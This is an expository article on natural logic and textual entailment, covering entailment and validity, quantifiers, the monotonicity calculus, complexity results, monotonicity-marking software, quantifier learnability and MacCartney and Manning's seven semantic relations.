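# Natural logic and textual entailment

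## What it means for one sentence to follow from another

Natural logic is a family of formal systems that derive conclusions directly from sentences of ordinary language, without first translating them into logical notation. Textual entailment is a looser relation between texts, which computer scientists define by what a typical reader would infer. Both are accounts of when one sentence follows from another, and on a great many pairs of sentences they agree. Take the sentence "Tina is a brown bird" and three candidates for what might follow from it:

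- Tina is a bird.
- Tina can fly.
- Tina is a cat.

The sentence one starts from is the *premise*, and each candidate is a *hypothesis*. No possible situation makes the premise true and "Tina is a bird" false, so that inference is *valid*, or deductive. "Tina can fly" is only probable, because Tina might be a chick or an ostrich, or have a broken wing. This is a *likely* inference, which some writers call plausible. Winter (2016), in the textbook *Elements of Formal Semantics*, distinguishes the two kinds by testing whether a speaker can assert the premise and then deny the conclusion. A speaker can sensibly say "Tina is a bird, but she cannot fly, because she is a penguin", whereas "Tina is tall and thin, but she is not thin" is incoherent. "Tina is a cat" cannot be true if the premise is.

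Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labeling such pairs as *entailment*, *contradiction* or *neutral*. "Tina is a bird" is labeled entailment, and "Tina is a cat" is labeled contradiction. "Tina is hungry" is neutral, since the premise gives no reason to believe or doubt it. The label for "Tina can fly" depends on what "entailment" means. It is neutral if entailment means valid inference, but probably entailment if the term covers whatever an ordinary reader would conclude.

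### Validity

Coppock and Champollion (2025), in *Invitation to Formal Semantics*, call an argument valid when its conclusion is true in every case in which all its premises are true. An argument is shown to be invalid by a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. They give this example: all cats are animals, some animals are black, so some cats are black. Every line is true, but the argument is invalid. The flaw is easier to see when letters replace the terms: all C are A, some A are B, so some C are B. If there are three objects, all of them A, and only one is C and only a different one is B, the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

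An argument can be valid even when every line of it is false. From "lemonade is made from watermelon" and "watermelon is a type of vegetable" it follows that lemonade is made from a type of vegetable. Logicians call a valid argument *sound* only if its premises are also true. Whether a hypothesis follows is therefore a separate question from whether it is true, and it is easy to answer one when asked the other.

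Coppock and Champollion deliberately leave the word "case" open, because different choices give different notions of validity. If letters replace the nouns, validity depends only on logical words such as "all" and "some". "A dog entered the room" then does not entail "An animal entered the room", because the letter for "dog" could stand for anything. Winter still counts this as an entailment, and remarks that classical logic never treated such inferences systematically. The cases that matter to natural logic are possible situations in which words keep their meanings. Every dog in such a situation is an animal, so the entailment holds.

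### Meanings as sets

This idea becomes exact when meanings are treated as sets. In the standard treatment, the noun "triangle" denotes (stands for) the set of all triangles, and phrases like "brown bird" and "can fly" also denote sets of things. A name denotes a single individual. A sentence denotes the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is one complete way things could have been. *Introduction to Semantics* (Esipova, Theiler and Champollion, 2020) teaches this treatment with drawings of shapes.

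Winter gives an example with three individuals, *a*, *b* and *c*, in which "Tina" denotes *a*. In a situation where "thin" denotes {*a*, *b*}, "Tina is thin" is true because *a* belongs to that set. In a situation where "thin" denotes {*b*, *c*}, the sentence is false. The sentence denotes the set of all situations in which it is true.

Back to the birds. In every situation the brown birds lie inside the set of birds, so wherever Tina is among the brown birds she is also among the birds. An inclusion between two sets of things has turned into an inclusion between two sets of situations. Write [p] for the situations in which the premise is true and [h] for those in which the hypothesis is true. On the strict reading of the labels:

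- entailment means [p] ⊆ [h], every p-situation is an h-situation;
- contradiction means [p] ∩ [h] = ∅, no situation is both;
- neutral covers everything else.

Winter's own formulation uses 1 for true and 0 for false, and requires that the premise's value not exceed the hypothesis's in any situation. This is the same condition, because it fails only if the premise is true and the hypothesis is false in some situation.

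"Tina can fly" is neutral here, because in some situations where Tina is a brown bird, she can't fly. Inclusion is all or nothing, so the label is the same whether brown birds fail to fly in one situation out of a thousand or in nine out of ten. Distinguishing these cases would require assigning probabilities to the situations.

The definition gives odd results in extreme cases. A premise that contradicts itself is true in no situation, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so such a premise entails everything (and contradicts everything as well). MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, set these sentences aside because they are rare in everyday speech, which seems fair. A mathematical truth, by contrast, holds in every situation and therefore follows from any premise. "Tina is a bird" entails even the hardest theorem, though no reader would infer it. Coppock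 and Champollion acknowledge that this treatment is coarse, since it gives all mathematical truths the same set of situations even though a person can know one of them and not another.

### Quantifiers, and translation into first-order logic

Words such as "every", "some", "no" and "most" are quantifiers. They name no set of their own. Van Benthem (2007), in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, treats each as a relation between two sets, here A for the birds and B for the things that fly:

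| Sentence | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Every bird flies | A ⊆ B |
| Some bird flies | A ∩ B has at least one member |
| No bird flies | A ∩ B is empty |
| Most birds fly | A ∩ B has more members than the part of A outside B |

Quantifiers are a large part of why logicians have distrusted the surface form of sentences. If Alaska is north of the U.S. capital, and the U.S. capital is north of Florida, it follows that Alaska is north of Florida. Coppock and Champollion give an argument that looks grammatically the same but is invalid, with "no U.S. state" in place of "the U.S. capital": Florida is north of no U.S. state (ignoring Hawaii), and no U.S. state is north of Alaska, so Florida is north of Alaska.

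The usual remedy since Frege has been to translate each sentence into a formal language and reason there. In first-order logic, the most common such language, variables like *x* range over individuals, predicates apply to them, and the signs ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is") do the quantifying. "Every man walks" becomes

∀x (man(x) → walk(x))

which one reads as "for every thing x, if x is a man, then x walks". The formula has the right truth conditions, and exact rules of proof apply to it. But Partee, in *On the history of the question of whether natural language is "illogical"*, points out that no single piece of it means "every man". Everything in the formula except "walk" comes from that phrase.

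Sánchez Valencia (1991) extends this complaint in *Studies on Natural Logic and Categorial Grammar*. Before the logic can be applied, somebody has to understand the English sentence and choose a formula with the same truth conditions, and no systematic rule governs that choice. "All men are perceptive" and "Every man is perceptive" translate into the same formula. But when "not" is added to both, at least some speakers take "All men are not perceptive" to mean that not all are, and "Every man is not perceptive" to mean that none is. "Most" cannot be expressed in first-order logic.

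A stock classroom example makes the contrast with natural logic easy to see. All horses are animals, so all horse tails are animal tails. Van Benthem gives the first-order version, with H for horse, A for animal, T for tail and R for the relation between a tail and its owner. From ∀x (Hx → Ax) one has to derive

∀x ((Tx ∧ ∃y (Hy ∧ Rxy)) → (Tx ∧ ∃y (Ay ∧ Rxy))).

The same inference can be made without the notation by changing one word. In the truism "Every horse tail is a horse tail", replacing the second "horse" with the more general "animal" gives the conclusion, "Every horse tail is an animal tail". The substitution rules of natural logic explain why this replacement is valid for the second "horse" but not the first.

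### Two lines of work

Aristotle's syllogistic, the oldest system of this type, covers sentences of the forms "every S is P", "some S is P", "no S is P" and "not every S is P". Its patterns stay close to ordinary sentences, though not always comfortably. To fit "Every philosopher wanders" into the scheme, as Sánchez Valencia notes, one may have to say "Every philosopher is a thing that wanders". Medieval logicians went on to study which contexts allow a term to be swapped for a wider or a narrower one, in sentences well beyond Aristotle's four. Van Benthem also finds the idea in China, among the Mohists of the fifth century BC: a white horse is a horse, so to ride a white horse is to ride a horse. They had noticed trouble too. Robbers are people, but to abound in robbers is not to abound in people. (What counts as "many" depends on what one is counting.)

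Modern logic pushed this tradition aside. Frege compared ordinary language to the eye and his own notation to the microscope. In 1970 the linguist George Lakoff gave the name "natural logic" to a logic that would capture the valid inferences of natural language and also fit linguists' account of its grammar. Around the same time, Richard Montague showed that rules could assign set-based meanings to a good part of English, which greatly weakened the charge that ordinary language has no logic. In 1979 Patrick Suppes built a proof system that worked on parsed English sentences, but it needed about 75 rules. Sánchez Valencia observed that those rules reduce to a common pattern, with one version for places that accept a more general word and another for places that accept a more specific word. Van Benthem had proposed the method for finding such places in 1986, and Sánchez Valencia worked it out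 in full in a 1991 dissertation, producing the *monotonicity calculus*.

These logicians wanted rules that apply to the sentence itself. The rules have to operate on sentences together with their grammatical analysis, because "old men and women walk" entails "old women walk" on one grouping of the words but not on the other. Van Benthem admits he is not entirely happy about this. A calculus that requires a full parse is some way from the quick, shallow reasoning people seem to do.

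The other line of work began with an engineering problem. Programs that answer questions, summarise news or search documents all have to recognise when different wordings support the same conclusion, but in the early 2000s researchers in each area were building and testing their own methods separately. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini proposed a common test, *recognising textual entailment* (RTE), and described it in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). The research network PASCAL backed the challenge, and seventeen teams submitted systems. Annotators collected pairs of short texts from seven kinds of application and marked whether the first text entailed the second, with equal numbers of True and False pairs. In one of the organisers' examples, the question is "What does Peugeot manufacture?" and the text "Chrétien visited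 Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" counts as entailing that Peugeot manufactures cars. This does not strictly follow, since a firm may own a car factory and make nothing in it, but the organisers had told annotators to mark an inference True when it was very probable though not certain.

The challenge's organizers knew that logicians also had a notion of entailment, but declared the relation between that notion and their own beyond the scope of the challenge. This was reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted a practical measure of whether a program had understood a text, and people who use a question-answering program rarely need a proof.

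The challenge became a series, and NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) still based entailment on what a human reader would consider most likely true. The first three rounds used two labels, entailment and non-entailment. The fourth split non-entailment into contradiction and everything else, producing the three labels used today. The name "natural language inference" gradually replaced "textual entailment", and the large datasets released from 2015 onwards use it.

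MacCartney and Manning brought the two lines of work together at Stanford, taking up natural logic as a middle way between two kinds of RTE system. A system that translated sentences into first-order logic had found proofs for fewer than 4% of the pairs in the first RTE test set. Systems that compared words and sentence structure did better overall but took almost no account of quantifiers. For example, "Every firm polled saw costs grow more than expected, even after adjusting for inflation" entails "Every big company in the poll reported cost increases." Replacing "every" with "most" in both sentences leaves just as much overlap in wording, but the inference no longer holds.

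### Two senses of "monotonic"

In natural logic, a "monotonic" function is one that preserves order. Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, illustrate this with arithmetic. If a ≤ b, then 7 + a ≤ 7 + b, so adding seven is monotonic, while taking the negative reverses the order and is "antitonic". Places in a sentence can likewise preserve or reverse order when a word is replaced with a more general one, and the monotonicity calculus tracks which places do which.

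In the study of everyday reasoning, "monotonic" describes a style of inference in which new information never cancels an old conclusion. Valid inference is always monotonic, because adding a premise can only shrink the set of situations under consideration, and if the larger set lay inside [h], so does the smaller one. Likely inference is *nonmonotonic*, or *defeasible*. For example, "Tina can fly" was a good guess until we learned that Tina is a penguin.

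Both usages come from the mathematical idea of preserving an order, but they are independent. The step from "No bird sings" to "No brown bird sings" relies on a position where the order reverses, which Icard and Moss would mark as antitonic. The step is still valid, and no further fact about birds will change that.

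## Monotonicity: replacing a word by a more general or more specific one

In "Every horse tail is a horse tail", one can safely change the second "horse" to "animal" but not the first, since "Every animal tail is a horse tail" is false. The two positions differ in monotonicity. Computing it requires a parse of the sentence and a short list of facts about words like "every".

### Upward, downward and neither

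The definition relies on an order among meanings, in which x ≤ y means that x is at least as specific as y. For nouns and verb phrases, the order is set inclusion, so horse ≤ animal and run ≤ move. For sentences, it is entailment. Van Benthem extended the order to all other kinds of phrase. Van Eijck's *Natural Logic for Natural Language* illustrates this with quantifiers. There, "at least three" ≤ "at least two" because "at least three Ns V" entails "at least two Ns V" for any noun N and verb V.

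A sentence with a gap, such as "Every ___ sings", then acts as a function f from the meaning of whatever fills the gap to the meaning of the completed sentence.

- f is *upward monotone* if x ≤ y always gives f(x) ≤ f(y).
- f is *downward monotone* if x ≤ y always gives f(y) ≤ f(x).
- f is *non-monotone* if neither holds.

A true sentence therefore stays true when a word in an upward position is replaced by a more general one, or a word in a downward position by a more specific one. A quantifier has two such positions, called its arguments: the noun it combines with (A) and the predicate (B).

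| Quantifier | Noun A | Predicate B | A valid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | up | up | Some brown bird sings loudly, so some bird sings |
| every | down | up | Every bird sings loudly, so every brown bird sings |
| no | down | down | No bird sings, so no brown bird sings loudly |
| not every | up | down | Not every brown bird sings, so not every bird sings loudly |
| most | neither | up | Most birds sing loudly, so most birds sing |

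The entries follow from the set definitions of the quantifiers. "Every bird sings" means that the set of birds lies inside the set of singers, which remains true if the set of birds shrinks or the set of singers grows. The noun position of "most" is neither downward nor upward, as an example with ten birds, three of them brown, shows. If only the seven others sing, most birds sing but most brown birds do not, so the position is not downward. If only the brown ones sing, most brown birds sing but most birds do not, so it is not upward. "Exactly three" has no direction in either position. Icard and Moss point out that entering "neither" throughout the table would make no false statement but would lose the inferences.

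Words like "any", "ever" and "at all" provide a rough test for downward positions in English, because they mostly occur there. "No one found any evidence" is grammatical, but "Everyone found any evidence" is not. The match is imperfect, since "Do you have any evidence?" is also grammatical and a question is not obviously downward. Icard and Moss call the connection between the logic and the grammar "still somewhat mysterious".

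### Marking a sentence

Now take "Nobody can enter without a valid passport". The parse has to show which phrase acts as a function on which:

nobody ( can ( [without (a (valid passport))] enter ) )

Here "nobody" applies to everything after it, and "without a valid passport" applies to "enter". The list of word facts has "nobody" and "without" as downward, and "can", "a" and "valid" as upward. The algorithm, which goes back to van Benthem, works from the whole sentence towards the words:

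1. Mark the whole sentence "up".
2. Wherever a function applies to an argument, give the function the mark of the phrase they form together.
3. Give the argument that same mark if the function is upward, the opposite mark if it is downward, and no mark if it is neither.
4. Continue until every word has been reached. Nothing inside an unmarked argument gets a mark.

So "nobody" is up, and its argument, "can enter without a valid passport", is down. "Can" changes nothing, so "enter without a valid passport" is also down, and so are both of its parts, "enter" and "without a valid passport". Inside the latter phrase "without" stays down but reverses the mark of its own argument, which makes "a valid passport" up. The words come out as follows:

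nobody↑ can↓ enter↓ without↓ a↑ valid↑ passport↑

If every function in a sentence has a direction, a word's position is upward when an even number of downward functions apply to phrases containing the word, and downward when the number is odd. In "Nobody can enter without a passport", the number is two for "passport" ("nobody" and "without"), one for "enter" ("nobody"), and zero for "nobody".

These marks allow several inferences. "Valid passport" ≤ "passport", and "valid passport" is in an upward position, so it follows that nobody can enter without a passport. "Enter" is in a downward position, so it follows that nobody can enter at night without a valid passport. Quantifiers can also be replaced, for example "nobody" by the weaker "nobody or almost nobody". It does not follow that nobody can enter without a valid Dutch passport, because this replaces a phrase in an upward position with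 a more specific one.

Sánchez Valencia's original procedure first marked the arguments of individual words, then carried those marks through the tree, and finally counted plus and minus signs along the path to the root. Van Eijck's version computes the marks in a single pass from the root down.

The monotonicity calculus adds rules of proof to the marks. Icard and Moss use five. Everything is ≤ itself, and ≤ chains together (from t ≤ u and u ≤ v, infer t ≤ v). Given u ≤ v, one may put v for u in an upward position, or u for v in a downward position. Finally, if one function is ≤ another, the same holds of their results when both apply to the same argument. Here is a short proof:

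1. cat ≤ animal (assumed)
2. every animal ≤ every cat (from 1, downward position)
3. every ≤ most (assumed)
4. every cat ≤ most cats (from 3, same argument)
5. every animal ≤ most cats (from 2 and 4)
6. "Every animal runs" ≤ "Most cats run" (from 5, same argument)

The proof is correct given its assumptions, but the assumption in line 3 requires that cats exist. If there are no cats, "every cat runs" is true on the set definition, because the empty set is a subset of every set, while "most cats run" is false.

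Icard and Moss apply the same rules when the order is between places or times rather than sets of things. For example, "more than six hours" ≤ "more than two hours", so if every play that lasts more than two hours is too long, so is every play that lasts more than six hours.

### Syllogisms from three rules

Aristotle's syllogisms make a good test of how far substitution goes. Van Eijck shows that three rules account for all of the valid ones:

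- *monotonicity*, as above, where the premise "every P is Q" supplies P ≤ Q, and "no P is Q" supplies P ≤ non-Q;
- *symmetry*, which swaps the two terms of "some" and "no" ("no cat is a penguin", so "no penguin is a cat");
- *existential import*, the assumption that every term applies to something, which gives "some P is Q" from "every P is Q".

There are only finitely many valid patterns, so van Eijck could check them all by computer. Each uses the monotonicity rule exactly once. The most complicated is the one medieval logicians called *fesapo*: no cat is a penguin, every penguin is a bird, so some bird is not a cat. The derivation goes:

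1. No cat is a penguin. (premise)
2. No penguin is a cat. (from 1, symmetry)
3. Every penguin is a bird. (premise)
4. Some penguin is a bird. (from 3, existential import)
5. Some bird is a penguin. (from 4, symmetry)
6. Some bird is a non-cat. (from 5, monotonicity, since line 2 gives penguin ≤ non-cat)

People find this hard. Van Eijck cites data from Chater and Oaksford in which people recognised the conclusion as valid in only 8% of cases. In 61% of cases they wrongly accepted "no bird is a cat" instead.

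Modern logicians usually drop existential import because they read "every" as set inclusion, which makes an "every" sentence true when nothing fits its subject noun. Fesapo is then valid only with the extra premise that there are penguins.

The approach extends to some numerical quantifiers. If all but at most two of the guests are adults, and all but at most three of the adults drink wine, then all but at most five of the guests drink wine, because the exceptions add up.

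Monotonicity also explains the old rule of thumb that the term shared by the premises of a syllogism must be "distributed" in at least one of them. Traditional logicians taught this rule but had trouble explaining what "distributed" meant. On the modern reading, which van Eijck takes from Arthur Prior and Wilfrid Hodges, a term is distributed if it is in a downward position. The invalid argument "all cats are animals, some animals are black, so some cats are black" breaks the rule because "animals" is in an upward position in both premises.

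### What a completeness result means

A proof system is *sound* if it derives only valid conclusions and *complete* if it derives all of them. "Valid" here means true in every model, so which conclusions are valid depends on what counts as a model. In the monotonicity calculus, a model may give each word any meaning that fits its marks and the assumed facts. "Every" can stand for any function that is downward in the noun and upward in the predicate, even one unrelated to inclusion. A completeness theorem for such a calculus therefore shows that it derives everything that follows from the marks and the assumed facts. It leaves open how many valid English inferences depend on more than that.

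Icard and Moss proved the calculus sound, and complete for a class of models wider than the intended one. They conjectured that it is also complete for the intended models, in which every function of the right kind counts as a possible meaning. *A Completeness Result for Inequational Reasoning in a Full Higher-Order Setting* (Moss and Icard, 2022) gave the first completeness theorem for intended models, but only for a language without variables and with several rules added to the logic. The theorem also requires that any two basic meanings have something above both and something below both.

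An example shows why that condition on basic meanings requires more rules. Suppose f is upward, g is downward, and f ≤ g. If some c lies above both a and b, then f(a) ≤ f(c) ≤ g(c) ≤ g(b). Such a c always exists in the restricted models, so f(a) ≤ g(b) holds even when no such c appears in the premises, but the five basic rules cannot derive it in that case.

Because of this restriction, the theorem does not cover the models semanticists usually use for language. In those models, individuals are comparable only with themselves, so nothing lies above both Tina and Mary. Moss and Icard believe the basic system is complete without the restriction, but they did not prove it.

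Another question is whether the marking procedure finds every monotone position. For first-order logic, Lyndon's theorem from the 1950s gives a qualified yes, because a formula is upward in a predicate exactly when some equivalent formula has that predicate only under even numbers of negations. Van Benthem proved a counterpart for a restricted categorial grammar, a grammar in which phrases combine as functions and arguments. When he wrote his history, the question was still open for richer systems with "and", "or" and "not".

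### How hard it is to decide what follows

First-order logic has complete proof systems but is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every argument, whether it is valid. Validity can be much easier to decide in small fragments of English. In *Logics for the Relational Syllogistic*, Pratt-Hartmann and Moss (2008) started from Aristotle's four sentence forms and added one construction at a time. For each fragment, they asked whether a finite list of syllogism-like rules is complete and how hard it is, in the worst case, for a computer to decide validity.

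| Added to Aristotle's forms | Example | Complete finite rules? | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | Some artist is not a beekeeper | yes | easy (logarithmic memory) |
| negated nouns | Every non-artist is a beekeeper | yes | easy (logarithmic memory) |
| transitive verbs | Every carpenter admires some writer | only with a proof by contradiction as the last step | easy (logarithmic memory) |
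| transitive verbs and relative clauses | Everything which kills a man kills an animal | yes, with proof by contradiction at any step | co-NP-complete (no fast method known) |
| transitive verbs and negated nouns | Some non-artist admires every non-writer | no | exponential time |

The problem takes little computation with only transitive verbs or only negated nouns. With both, it becomes exponentially hard, and no finite list of rules is complete. To prove the incompleteness, Pratt-Hartmann and Moss constructed ever larger sets of sentences, each contradictory only as a whole. Removing any two of certain key sentences leaves a set that entails only its own members. A rule uses only a fixed number of premises at a time, so it yields nothing new from a large enough set.

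Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, consider harder fragments of language. They ask whether a set of sentences can all be true together. This is equivalent to testing validity, since an argument is valid exactly when its premises and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true. Adding pronouns, as in "Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him", raises the worst-case complexity to nondeterministic exponential time. *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* gives the same complexity for a fragment that combines numerical quantifiers with transitive verbs and relative clauses.

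In a syllogistic fragment with size comparisons and negated nouns, one can state that there are exactly as many birds as non-birds, which in a finite world requires an even number of things. But *Finite Spectra of Syllogistic Logic with Cardinality Comparisons* (2026) shows that no sentences of this fragment can express in the same way that the number of things is divisible by three.

Pratt-Hartmann objected to natural logic in 2004, writing that for all but the poorest fragments, reasoning with the syntax of ordinary language would "confer no advantage whatever". Van Eijck answers that marking a parsed sentence is always fast, and that the hard part is deciding whether ≤ holds between complicated phrases. A program can draw many sound conclusions from a partial list of ≤ facts. For example, WordNet, a database of English words, records that a cat is a feline, a feline is a mammal and a mammal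 is an animal.

Worst cases may also be rare. Madusanka and colleagues generated random sets of sentences and found that most were clearly consistent or clearly inconsistent. Hard problems occurred mainly within a narrow range of ratios of sentences to nouns and verbs. The objection therefore seems strong against natural logic as a complete theory of reasoning, but much weaker against it as a quick way to draw some conclusions.

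### Marking real text

To mark arbitrary text, a program needs a parser and a list of words with their directions. The list can be short, as in *LangPro* (2017), a theorem prover for natural logic that has about twenty hand-entered items, mostly quantifiers, with "every" listed as downward then upward. A program can also learn the list from text. Icard and Moss report a method by Danescu and colleagues, who looked for words that occur with "any", "ever" and the like more often than their overall frequency predicts. About 80% of the words the method picked out were downward, and many were missing from earlier lists.

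Parsers differ in how directly they supply what the algorithm needs. *ccg2mono* uses a categorial grammar, whose trees already show functions and arguments. In "Every cat that Fido chased ran", a marker of this type puts a downward arrow on each word of "cat that Fido chased" and an upward arrow on "every" and "ran". Other parsers record only links between pairs of words, such as "subject of" or "determiner of". MacCartney and Manning's program NatLog applies hand-written patterns to such links. *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees* (2021) describes a marker for a scheme of about forty types of link, designed for use across many languages.

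Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019) built *MonaLog*, a deliberately simple inference engine, from these parts. It performed comparably to heavier logical systems on SICK, a standard set of simple English sentence pairs. The position paper *Monotonicity Reasoning as a Bridge Between Linguistic Theory and NLI* collects the scores. Logical systems are usually right when they find an entailment or contradiction, but they miss many: one prover had a precision of 98% and a recall of 58%. NeuralLog, which combines monotonicity with a neural network, labelled 90.3% of pairs correctly. This figure fell to 74.7% without monotonicity and to 71.4% without the component that handles differences in wording and sentence structure.

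Marking goes wrong in several ways.

A word's mark can depend on which quantifier takes wide scope. Van Benthem's example is "No mortal man can slay every dragon". On the natural reading, no man can slay them all, so "dragon" is up and the sentence entails that no mortal man can slay every animal. On the strained reading, no man can slay any dragon, so "dragon" is down. A marker has to choose a reading, although five of the seven words have the same mark on both. Sometimes ambiguity doesn't affect an inference. It is hard to say exactly when "Most Americans who know a foreign language speak it at home" is true, since some people know two. Yet on any reading it entails that most of them speak it at home or at work, because the predicate of "most" is upward.

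Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, treat "many" as upward in the predicate: if many Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work, many ride a bike to work. Van Benthem agrees that this holds if "many" means "more than some fixed number". But he thinks it more likely that the standard depends on what is being counted, in which case "many" is upward in neither the noun nor the predicate. For example, a thousand riders may be many for heavy bikes but few for bikes in general.

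"Only" is harder to classify. If "Only birds sing" means that all singers are birds, it is upward in "birds" and downward in "sing", the reverse of "every". But many speakers also take it to imply that birds do sing. On that reading, "Only birds sing" does not entail "Only birds sing at night", because it could be that no birds sing at night. Linguists also disagree about whether "only" belongs to the same grammatical category as "every".

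Whether a word can safely be replaced may depend on its context. Dropping an adverb normally gives a more general phrase that still follows, but "They verbally attacked the president" hardly supports "They attacked the president", which suggests violence. Adjectives also differ in whether they allow the noun after them to be replaced. A blonde friend is a blonde acquaintance, but a best friend need not be a best acquaintance, so "best" has to block the monotonicity mark of the noun after it. Pronouns can also make a chain of substitutions invalid. If everyone with a child owns a garden, and everyone who owns a garden waters it, carelessly replacing "owns a garden" with "waters it" gives "Everyone with a child waters it", where "it" now seems to mean the child.

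**Parser errors.** In "Johan harmed no men and ladies", "ladies" is marked down if "no" covers both nouns and up if it covers only "men". A parser that chooses the wrong grouping reverses the mark. Because each mark depends on all the functions above it in the tree, an error high up can reverse the marks on every word below it.

### Are monotone quantifiers easier to learn?

Nearly every simple quantifier word in the world's languages seems to be monotone in its predicate. Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed this as a universal in 1981. Their proposal also allowed quantifiers that combine an upward and a downward one, such as "exactly three" (at least three and at most three). No known language has a single word for "an even number of". One explanation is that people use single words for meanings that are easy to learn and phrases for harder ones. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik review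 the evidence for this.

In their own 2019 experiment, they trained neural networks to judge whether sentences with an invented quantifier were true of a given scene. Across thirty runs, the networks generally learned the upward "at least 4" and the downward "at most 3" faster than the non-monotone "at least 6 or at most 2". Hand-picked pairs like these might be unrepresentative, so Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) generated a much wider range of quantifiers and measured how monotone each was by how much information the closest monotone quantifier gives about it. More monotone quantifiers were easier to learn.

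Carcassi and colleagues simulated how a learning preference in individuals could shape a language. They used 300 generations of small networks, each learning from the judgements of the one before. Under some settings, the quantifiers went from random to almost fully monotone.

The evidence from living learners is more mixed. Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026) taught adults an invented word, which they learned better when it meant "at least 3" than when it meant "between 3 and 6" or "an even number". Adults already know many monotone quantifiers, and many tried to match the new word to a familiar one. But the advantage also appeared among those who picked the wrong familiar word and those who learned without an explicit strategy. Baboons learned monotone rules and "between" rules equally well, and both more easily than rules with a gap in the middle. The baboon result is better evidence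 for a preference for unbroken ranges than for a preference for monotonicity.

The main rival explanation is simplicity. Van de Pol and colleagues found in 2023 that monotone quantifiers have shorter definitions on average in a logical language. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) compared the two accounts on the 2025 data. Ease of learning predicted monotonicity much better than definition length did, and adding length improved the prediction very little. They also object that length depends on the choice of logical symbols. In one set of 65,536 simple concepts, each needs at most eight symbols in a language with nine operators, but some need as many as thirty-five in a language with only "or" and "not". But networks have biases of their own. Two different kinds of network gave similar orderings, which is reassuring, but the claim that all sufficiently general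 learners would agree remains a conjecture.

### Inferences beyond substitution

Some valid inferences need more than the marks. "Not everyone cries" entails "Someone does not cry", but the calculus has no rule connecting "not every" with "some ... not". It also cannot derive "Everyone who likes every clarinetist likes Pat" from "Pat is a clarinetist". The second problem is easy to fix by adding the facts "every clarinetist" ≤ "Pat" ≤ "some clarinetist" whenever a premise makes Pat a clarinetist, as *Monotonicity Reasoning as a Bridge Between Linguistic Theory and NLI* suggests. One can then start from the truism "Everyone who likes every clarinetist likes every clarinetist" and replace the last "every clarinetist" with "Pat".

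MacCartney and Manning give a simpler case, the inference from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle". Neither "cat" nor "poodle" is more general than the other, so monotonicity doesn't allow replacing one with the other. Adding the fact cat ≤ non-poodle, much as the fesapo derivation used penguin ≤ non-cat, would require a separate entry for every pair of incompatible words, along with a rule to turn "is a non-poodle" into "is not a poodle". MacCartney and Manning instead made exclusion between meanings a relation in its own right.

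## Seven relations between meanings and how they combine

The monotonicity calculus uses one relation, "at least as specific as". MacCartney and Manning replaced it with seven, some of which express exclusion, and gave rules for carrying them from words to sentences and for chaining them. MacCartney's *Natural Language Inference* (2009) develops the same system at greater length.

### From sixteen relations to seven

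Two sets, x and y, divide the universe of everything under discussion into four regions: things in both sets, things only in x, things only in y, and things in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns, and any two sets fit exactly one of them. In nine of the patterns, x or y is empty or contains the whole universe. MacCartney and Manning drop those nine and keep the other seven.

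| Relation of x to y | Empty regions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | only x; only y | couch, sofa |
| forward entailment | only x | crow, bird |
| reverse entailment | only y | European, French |
| negation | both; neither | human, nonhuman |
| alternation | both | cat, dog |
| cover | neither | animal, nonhuman |
| independence | none | hungry, hippo |

The old relation ≤ has been split into equivalence and forward entailment. In both negation and alternation, nothing belongs to both x and y. Under negation everything belongs to one or the other, as with human and nonhuman, while under alternation some things belong to neither, as a hamster is neither a cat nor a dog. Most antonyms are therefore in alternation, since water, for example, can be neither hot nor cold. Few pairs of ordinary words are related by cover, but it is included because negating two terms in alternation produces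 it. For example, everything is either not a cat or not a dog, and a hamster is both.

The definitions also apply to sentences, treated as sets of situations. Two sentences are in alternation if no situation makes both true but some situation makes both false. A name counts as a set with one member, so "JFK" and "FDR" are in alternation.

Independence is the least informative of the seven relations and by far the most common among arbitrary sets. By MacCartney's formula for the number of pairs in each relation, it covers about 78% of all pairs of sets in a universe of ten things and nearly 99% in a universe of twenty. It differs from statistical independence. Some birds can't fly, some things that fly aren't birds, and many things neither fly nor are birds, so "bird" and "can fly" are independent in this sense, even though being a bird makes flying much more likely. "Tina is a bird" therefore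 has the same relation to "Tina can fly" as it has to "Tina is hungry". The seven relations make finer distinctions than three labels do, but none of them represents an inference that is merely likely.

### The price of leaving out empty terms

MacCartney and Manning drop the nine patterns because a term that applies to nothing ("round square cupola") or to everything ("exists") does not sort the world into useful categories. MacCartney calls this a matter of convenience. One could keep all sixteen relations, but the tables would be much larger.

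The assumption is clearest with quantifiers. The system treats the relation from "every" to "some" as forward entailment, so "Every unicorn sings" entails "Some unicorn sings". This entailment requires existential import, which van Eijck needed for *fesapo* and which modern first-order logic drops. For the same reason, the system puts "every" and "no" in alternation, although "Every unicorn sings" and "No unicorn sings" are both true if there are no unicorns.

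Inferring "some" from "all" does little harm in most conversation, since someone who says that every guest has left is normally talking about actual guests. But the inference can fail for rules and warnings. "All trespassers will be prosecuted" is meant to prevent trespassing, yet the system would infer from it that some trespassers will be prosecuted.

### The procedure

To compare a premise with a hypothesis, the method proceeds as follows:

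1. Find a sequence of edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis. An edit deletes, inserts or replaces a word or phrase.
2. For each edit, determine the relation between the words before and after it.
3. *Project* that relation, which means working out what it becomes for the whole sentence.
4. *Join* the sentence relations along the sequence to get the relation between premise and hypothesis.

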